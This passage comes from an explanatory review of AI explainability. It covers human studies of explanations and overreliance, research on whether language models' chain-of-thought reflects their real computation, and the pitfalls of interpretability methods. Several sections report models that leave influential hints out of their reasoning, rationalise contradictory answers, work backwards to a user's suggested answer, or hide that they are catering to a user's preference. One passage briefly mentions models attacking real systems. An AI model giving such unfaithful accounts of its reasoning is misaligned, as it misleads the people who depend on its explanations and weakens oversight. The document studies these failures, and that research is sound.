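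Other studies of conversational systems have been more favourable. Kruschel and colleagues cite early evidence that people answer questions about a model faster and do better on objective tests of understanding with a conversational system than with a static display. But they also cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues as evidence that conversational explanations can lead people to accept an AI's recommendations too readily.

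### Data scientists and doctors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a readable model with charts, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age.

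Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that three labels for a person's type of employment, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker", meant the same thing. Three noticed that the data contained two versions of the same information about education. But ten recognised the broader problem that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants were less likely to do this. The tools sometimes helped data scientists find problems, but everyone had one, so we can't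 tell from this study how many problems they would have found without it.

An AI's prediction can improve doctors' accuracy while its explanation adds little more. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap to explain the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the further improvement was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, they might have credited the heatmap with a six-point gain that came mostly from the prediction.

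Highlights helped the radiologists in the 2024 study of lung lesions more than this. They may be more useful with some images than others, for instance where a small lesion is easy to miss but easy to recognise once someone points to it.

### Following right and wrong advice

People can understand a completely readable model and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results, while others were not shown how the model worked. The model used either two features or eight.

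People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, so they had learned something about the model. But they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large errors, which occurred for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both formulas included the number of bathrooms, so a careful reader could have suspected the cause.

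Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formulas gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual apartments. In one experiment, people estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, and those who saw a formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. Both changes helped people by directing their attention to the apartment, without telling them anything more about the model.

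Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were. On three sets of tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations from the AI did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

These effects can cancel out in the total score. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the 80 right answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they are correct 84 times. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers but reject only 8 of the wrong ones, and are again correct 84 times. The explanations seem to have had no effect, but people now accept 12 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8.

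People may also improve without paying much attention to the explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them recommendations from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, and 72 participants received no explanations.

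People were right 75.1% of the time when they decided less than two seconds after seeing the recommendation, and 66.8% of the time when they took over 20 seconds. This doesn't show that thinking longer made them less accurate, because they took nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, and those cases were probably harder.

### When explanations help

Bansal and colleagues observe that earlier studies found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's recommendations, even an empty reason, will make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The researchers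 acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects.

Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found explanations significantly improve people's performance on average. Interpreting that average requires knowing whether the comparison groups received the AI's recommendations without explanations or no help from the AI at all. A recommendation alone can produce most of the gain, as the neurosurgeons' results illustrate. Kruschel and colleagues, citing Haag's 2026 meta-analysis among other works, still consider the evidence limited on whether explanations enable people to find a model's errors and make better decisions.

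Some explanations do improve understanding on objective tests. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of a university admissions model, in which people understood the model better if they could experiment with it or see how it worked inside. Those who saw inside it did not feel they understood it better, perhaps because there was too much information. The review of medical imaging describes a study of 118 people without medical expertise, in which counterfactual pictures produced better understanding than LIME. That study compared explanations with each other, but not with having no explanation.

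The explanations that people find easiest to understand are not always the most useful. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests each. Counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy and feature attributions did not, although people found the counterfactuals less understandable. The counterfactuals made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, which is a benefit but is different from helping them reject bad advice.

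Baer and colleagues note that explanations have reduced overreliance in some studies. A likely reason for the difference is that some explanations let people check the answer. If a program reports that a contract allows early termination and highlights the relevant clause, a lawyer can read the clause to check. If a lending model gives scores of −12 for residence and −7 for debt, a loan officer can learn what influenced the model but cannot tell from the scores whether the applicant would repay. In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more errors when shown pictures of similar plates of food than when shown lists of ingredients, perhaps partly because they could compare the pictures themselves.

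People also have to check the AI's recommendations. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, such as having them decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. A company that chose based on what its users preferred would probably keep the explanations.

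## When a language model explains its own answer

Truss and colleagues had a language model describe charts about other models. People also ask language models to explain their own answers. A loan officer might ask a chatbot whether to approve an application, then ask why, and get two clear sentences about the applicant's debts.

Unlike LIME, which is separate from the model it explains, a language model explains its own answer the same way it writes the answer, by repeatedly picking a likely next word given the text so far. Nothing in that procedure makes it check which calculations produced the answer. It has learned from vast amounts of text in which people give reasons, so it can write a fluent, sensible explanation whether or not the explanation is true of the model. The two sentences about debt are plausible if they sound like good reasons for refusing a loan, but they are still unfaithful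 if the applicant's name was what changed the recommendation.

Whether the model writes its reasons before or after its answer also matters. A justification written after the answer may be accurate, but it cannot have influenced the answer. Reasoning written beforehand, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because each new word depends on the words already there. But the model does not have to follow what it has written. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the mistake. If the other sides were 5 and 12, the written steps would give 33, but the model would answer 30.

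### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention everything that influences their answers. They ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test of the simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. The pattern affected the answer by a route that this picture leaves out.

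Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar study in 2025 of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Suppose a model answers B to a question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the hints and the scoring, so no single percentage describes how fully a model reports what influenced its answers.

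Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes answered "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", and gave a coherent argument each time. Someone who asked only one of the questions would see nothing wrong. The study attributes the contradictory answers to biases that the arguments rationalise.

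### How Claude added 36 and 59

These experiments show that an explanation left something out, but they don't show what the model actually did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated that the sum was near 92. Another, running in parallel, determined that the sum ends in 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

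The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the ones in its training data, which mostly describe how people add.

The answer was right and the explanation would satisfy a teacher, but the explanation could mislead a reader about which sums the model might get wrong. Someone who believed it would look for mistakes in sums that require carrying. With the method the researchers found, the model might also fail on 33 + 52, which requires no carrying, if its rough estimate was too close to 90 for the model to choose between 85 and 95.

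The model explained 36 + 59 after answering, but Lindsey and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning written before an answer. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. It worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested, and its written steps matched the computation the researchers could see inside it.

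These are selected cases, so they show that a model's written reasoning can match its computation or differ from it, but not how often either happens. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat it as enough, including 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They call a chain of thought faithful only if it reasons soundly, contains steps that affect the answer, and discloses all the relevant causes. Their definition is stricter than this report's because it excludes accurate accounts of bad reasoning.

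Barez and colleagues also suggest why the text and the computation diverge. A language model does many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also match the question to similar ones from its training. If so, its written steps describe at most one of these routes. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

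Parallel routes make it harder to test whether a written step mattered. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12, it may never have used the step, or it may have switched to another route after the deletion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes deletion tests, which check whether a model needs its reasoning, from tests that insert an error into the reasoning to see whether the model follows it.

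Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought may omit a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, and attached it to the same question without the hint. The reasoning did not mention the professor, but it made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint had worked partly through the reasoning.

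This is good evidence that such reasoning is relevant, but it may do little to help a reader. Someone who sees a sincere-looking argument for C, with no mention of the professor, will wrongly expect the model to answer C without the hint too, and more confidence in the argument would only strengthen that expectation.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. But a reader normally sees only one attempt, and a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would reach almost 90% over 16. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option. The program that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was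 also unreliable, catching only 31% of the mentions. The 90% figure therefore remains in doubt, although the researchers' other tests gave the same results when they kept only chains with no hint words.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responds differently in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it need not mention the hint. METR therefore gave models harder clues, such as an email containing a puzzle, where adding 4 to the puzzle's solution gave the answer. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not solve without the clues, and the answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

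METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. In only three runs, a model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps it took to work the clue out. Models often failed to say that they were using a clue, but their written steps still showed it. In an invented example from METR, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. The dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can still see the calculation.

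Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues unusually often. Even so, the contrast with the simple hints is large, and it fits the other evidence. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, and its account of the method was wrong.

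This suggests that the loan officer can rely on some parts of an explanation more than others. If the model has to add up six debts and compare the total with an income, its written working probably shows much of what it did. But the model can favour certain names or neighbourhoods without writing out any steps, so an explanation that doesn't mention such a preference is only weak evidence that the model has none. The officer would learn more by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the model gives a different answer.

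### What tests of 2026 models found

Many chat products show users an answer and only some of the reasoning, or none. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It did so in neither place in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have learned about the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. Anthropic found much lower rates in 2025, but the models and tests were different, so the comparison does not establish that models have improved.

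Disclosure also depends on how information reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts stated which side the user favoured, while others included emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's files.

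The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and counted how often the model stated in its reasoning that it was choosing the answer to suit the user. All 15 models did this less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated outright, and less often when it came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the preference, but they did not prove that the preference caused each answer, so some answers may have matched it by coincidence. The pattern still matters for assistants that read people's email, because users may not remember what their emails reveal.

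Researchers disagree about whether models' explanations help people predict what the models will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model predict another's answers to related questions, with and without seeing the other model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. The study also concludes that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

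Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained less favourable results in *Would this change your answer?*, where they looked for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had evidently misled it. The researchers also trained other models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of further edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

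Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, so there was no sign of special self-knowledge. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A model's stated reasons could be a good guide to its behaviour in ordinary cases, where it does what one would expect, but a poor guide in the unusual cases that Karvonen and colleagues looked for. Testing the same models on both kinds of case would help to settle this.

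### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists found similar gaps in people's explanations long ago. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. The Qwen and Llama models predicted each other as well as themselves, so they too seem to have had little more insight into themselves than an onlooker would.

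The comparison does not hold for skills that people learn from instructions. Someone who says they carried the 1 probably did, because they were taught to add that way, but Claude gave the same explanation without having carried the 1. A model also writes its chain of thought before answering and can use it to reach the answer, whereas a shopper explains a choice after making it. Researchers can give a model the same question again with only the hint removed, as often as they like, but a shopper who has already chosen and explained a pair of stockings cannot make that choice afresh.

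## Explanations built from a network's internals

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by examining the activity inside it, so they didn't have to trust the model's account of its method. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, use only a model's inputs and outputs. But the numbers inside a network are unlabeled, so researchers have to decide which patterns to look for, what to call them, and whether an experiment has confirmed the label. They have been misled at each step.

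### From activations to a circuit

As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. So researchers also look for directions, which are combinations of neurons. In a layer with two neurons, one direction might be "both rise together" and another "the first rises while the second falls".

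A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions automatically. It approximates each list of activations *x* as a sum of directions *d* from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Each *z* measures how active a direction is. Training reduces the error of this approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so most *z* values are zero for any given word. The training does not take meaning into account. Researchers call the directions "features", but the word has a different sense here than in the features of a loan application.

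To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. Researchers then test the label by intervening on the network, using techniques such as activation patching. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations of one component, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

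The last step is to connect features into a circuit, a map of how they affect one another on the way to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the addition result. They train a more readable "replacement model" that uses features to imitate parts of the original. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, then prune the features and links that matter least. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the map's nodes, while the share of behaviour it explains falls by only 20%. A pruned map can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

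Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". On their map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. There was also a shortcut that bypassed some of these steps. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

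Software finds the directions and calculates the links, but people choose the size of the dictionary and how much to prune, interpret the features, and sort related ones by hand into groups such as "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

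The maps also have gaps. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for a small 18-layer model produced the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. For each prompt they study, they add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Even when the outputs match, the two models may compute them differently, which is why the interventions on the original model are important.

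### A neuron with three apparent meanings

A neuron's label can fit every example a researcher looks at and still be wrong. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and looked at the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. In those from novels, characters took documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. A researcher who had used only Quora would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responded to songs.

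Two people judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets chosen using neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, they also found one in 27 of 33 sets chosen using random directions. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of sentences.

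Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. The researchers advise testing a label on several datasets.

### Changing the answer through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead, although they seem safer than labels because they change what the network does. Makelov and colleagues showed this using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes *x* to the output.

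Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Setting *h*₃ to 5 works. The researcher might instead patch the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ rise together. Their total is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when it is 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by switching on *h*₂, which is dormant in every ordinary run, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

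Makelov and colleagues found what they considered the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before saying whom John gave some milk to, the model normally predicts "Mary". They looked for single directions that would push it towards "John" when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They searched one layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream, the main channel to which each layer adds its output.

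| What the researchers patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

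A loss of 100% would leave the model with no preference on average. Deleting the part that should make no difference removed most of the effect in the layer but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the direction in the residual stream a genuine success.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and they consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They had seen rates of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference is a better measure, because several components often share a task and three such shifts together would change the answer.

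Wu and colleagues also applied the deletion test to the three-unit network. It removed 80% of the effect of *h*₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal, so the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction would produce 2.6, which makes the genuine direction look worse. Rescaling what remains of each direction to its full length before patching makes both produce 5. Neither version of the test correctly distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because describing the hidden units in different coordinates would swap the two directions' roles.

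Their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. So researchers can control an answer through a part of the network that normally does little to produce it. The same may be true of editing a model's knowledge, since Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that researchers can change a fact by editing weights that do not seem to store it. Such an edit may be useful, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

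### Readable features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even when a network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Another language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge which words activated each feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more clearly for the smallest models.

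A random network still receives a given word in the same form each time, so a feature can respond reliably to that word. A label such as "the word *Tuesday*" would then accurately describe the text without describing anything the network had learned. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

The trained and random models did differ in a way these scores did not capture. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers depended less on individual words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The features of trained models may therefore be real, but a high readability score is not enough to show that they are.

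In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model, holding some of its parts at or near random values and training the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When researchers used the features to make targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So even the editing test, which intervenes on the model, did not show that the fully trained autoencoders had learned the right features.

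Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The missing directions could be the important ones for someone investigating a rare but dangerous behaviour.

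### Thousands of explanations for one rule

Sometimes too many explanations pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the same rule the lender used on the two-question form. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that followed the rule perfectly by themselves. The units of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways, on average.

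They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that responded to interventions as the steps of either algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Two explanations of a network can predict the same output for every input and still disagree about what would happen if part of the network were disabled. One engineer might think that the network approves applicants by detecting "at least one yes" and ruling out "both yes". Another might think that it detects "yes then no" and "no then yes" separately. The first engineer would expect the network to approve applicants who answered "yes" twice if the "both yes" detector were disabled, while the second would not believe that there was such a detector.

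The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several rules at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count all the circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear whether the problem is as severe there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

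They also consider whether a single explanation is necessary. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and use whichever is convenient. An engineer can likewise use either of two circuits if both correctly predict the effects of every change she might make to the network. Checking only that both reproduce the network's outputs doesn't show that they predict those effects.

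### Baselines and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis linked activity in parts of the fish's brain to the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some showed a link by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need protection against similar false discoveries and should be treated as statistical estimates.

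One safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the supposed mechanism. Suppose a researcher scores an explanation of a trained network, then runs the same method on 20 copies with random weights. If the method did no better on trained networks than on random ones, the original would score higher than all 20 copies one time in 21, or just under 5%. The paper also suggests resetting a single block of the network, shuffling the labels, or using a version from partway through training. Each comparison rules out a different alternative. For example, a feature already present early in training cannot be evidence of something the network learned later.

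A random baseline would help with a readable feature, but not with the 85 circuits, since every one of them correctly reproduces a rule the network has learned. To choose between such rivals, researchers need questions that the explanations answer differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the error of an explanation *e* as

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

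where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a particular unit to zero. This is close to Ylikoski's view of understanding as the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Researchers should keep some questions back while building the explanation, because one that fits only the interventions used to find it may fail on others.

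Asking more varied questions can reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. If several explanations still do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Choosing the simplest may not narrow them to one, since several can be equally simple. Networks also have backup routes, so disabling a component may have no effect even if the network normally uses it.

These tests check how well the explanation fits the network, and the paper excludes studies of what people understand. A map with hundreds of nodes could pass every test and still be too complicated for anyone to use.

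### Borrowing scale from physics

Researchers must also decide how much detail to include in an explanation. When they enlarge an autoencoder's dictionary, a feature for "scientist" may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation, a set of ideas from physics, to approach this choice. Creel used the same ideas in her dissertation to argue that explanations should include the reasons why the details they omit are irrelevant.

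A renormalisation step averages over the finest details of a system, then adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. As physicists repeat the step, some quantities become more important and others become negligible. If the fine details have little influence at the larger scale, physicists can ignore them. Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales. They want similar tools for neural networks, with limits on how much the discarded details could change the result. Such limits would be especially valuable for safety, because a detail that makes no difference on average might matter a great deal in one rare case.

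Physicists can order details by distance or energy, but "scale" is harder to define in a neural network. In a language model, it might mean the length of text, the strength of a pattern in the activations, or some combination, and these measures may order details differently. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a finished method, and do not assume that networks meet the strict conditions under which renormalisation works in physics.

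### Explanations that passed their tests

Some internal explanations have held up under demanding interventions. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when done at the line break, where the planning appeared on the map. The evidence would have been much weaker if the intervention had worked equally well everywhere. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the result does not show that Claude always plans its rhymes.

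The Texas experiment is persuasive for a similar reason. Damaging a model can easily produce a wrong answer, but the explanation predicted the specific answer "Sacramento". In other work, researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a game-playing network.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a large model people could ever understand. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that networks may be far easier to understand than they appear. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata returned to a neuron in an early image-recognition model that had seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata concluded that it responded to a V shape common to both. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the post little more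 than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Cammarata's reading of the neuron can at least be tested. If it is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes in pictures without cars or cats, and much less to cats photographed with no V visible. But one successful relabelling would not show that most neurons have equally simple meanings, and people can find a common property in almost any two things if they search long enough. Hilton's figure is also hard to interpret without an agreed way to count the workings of a model. It is compatible with Lindsey and colleagues' success on about a quarter of prompts, because each success reveals only a small part of the model.

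Two leading research groups have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that their Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team now works on detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning, and on finding the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks by models on real systems. Part of the reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a system needs to test the suspected cause, for instance by suppressing it and checking whether the model still attacks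 in the same situation, but doesn't need a map of the whole network.

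## When transparency is needed and which form helps

Even a partial understanding of a system may sometimes be unnecessary. Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in trusting a computer's results without understanding how it produced them.

### Trust based on reliability

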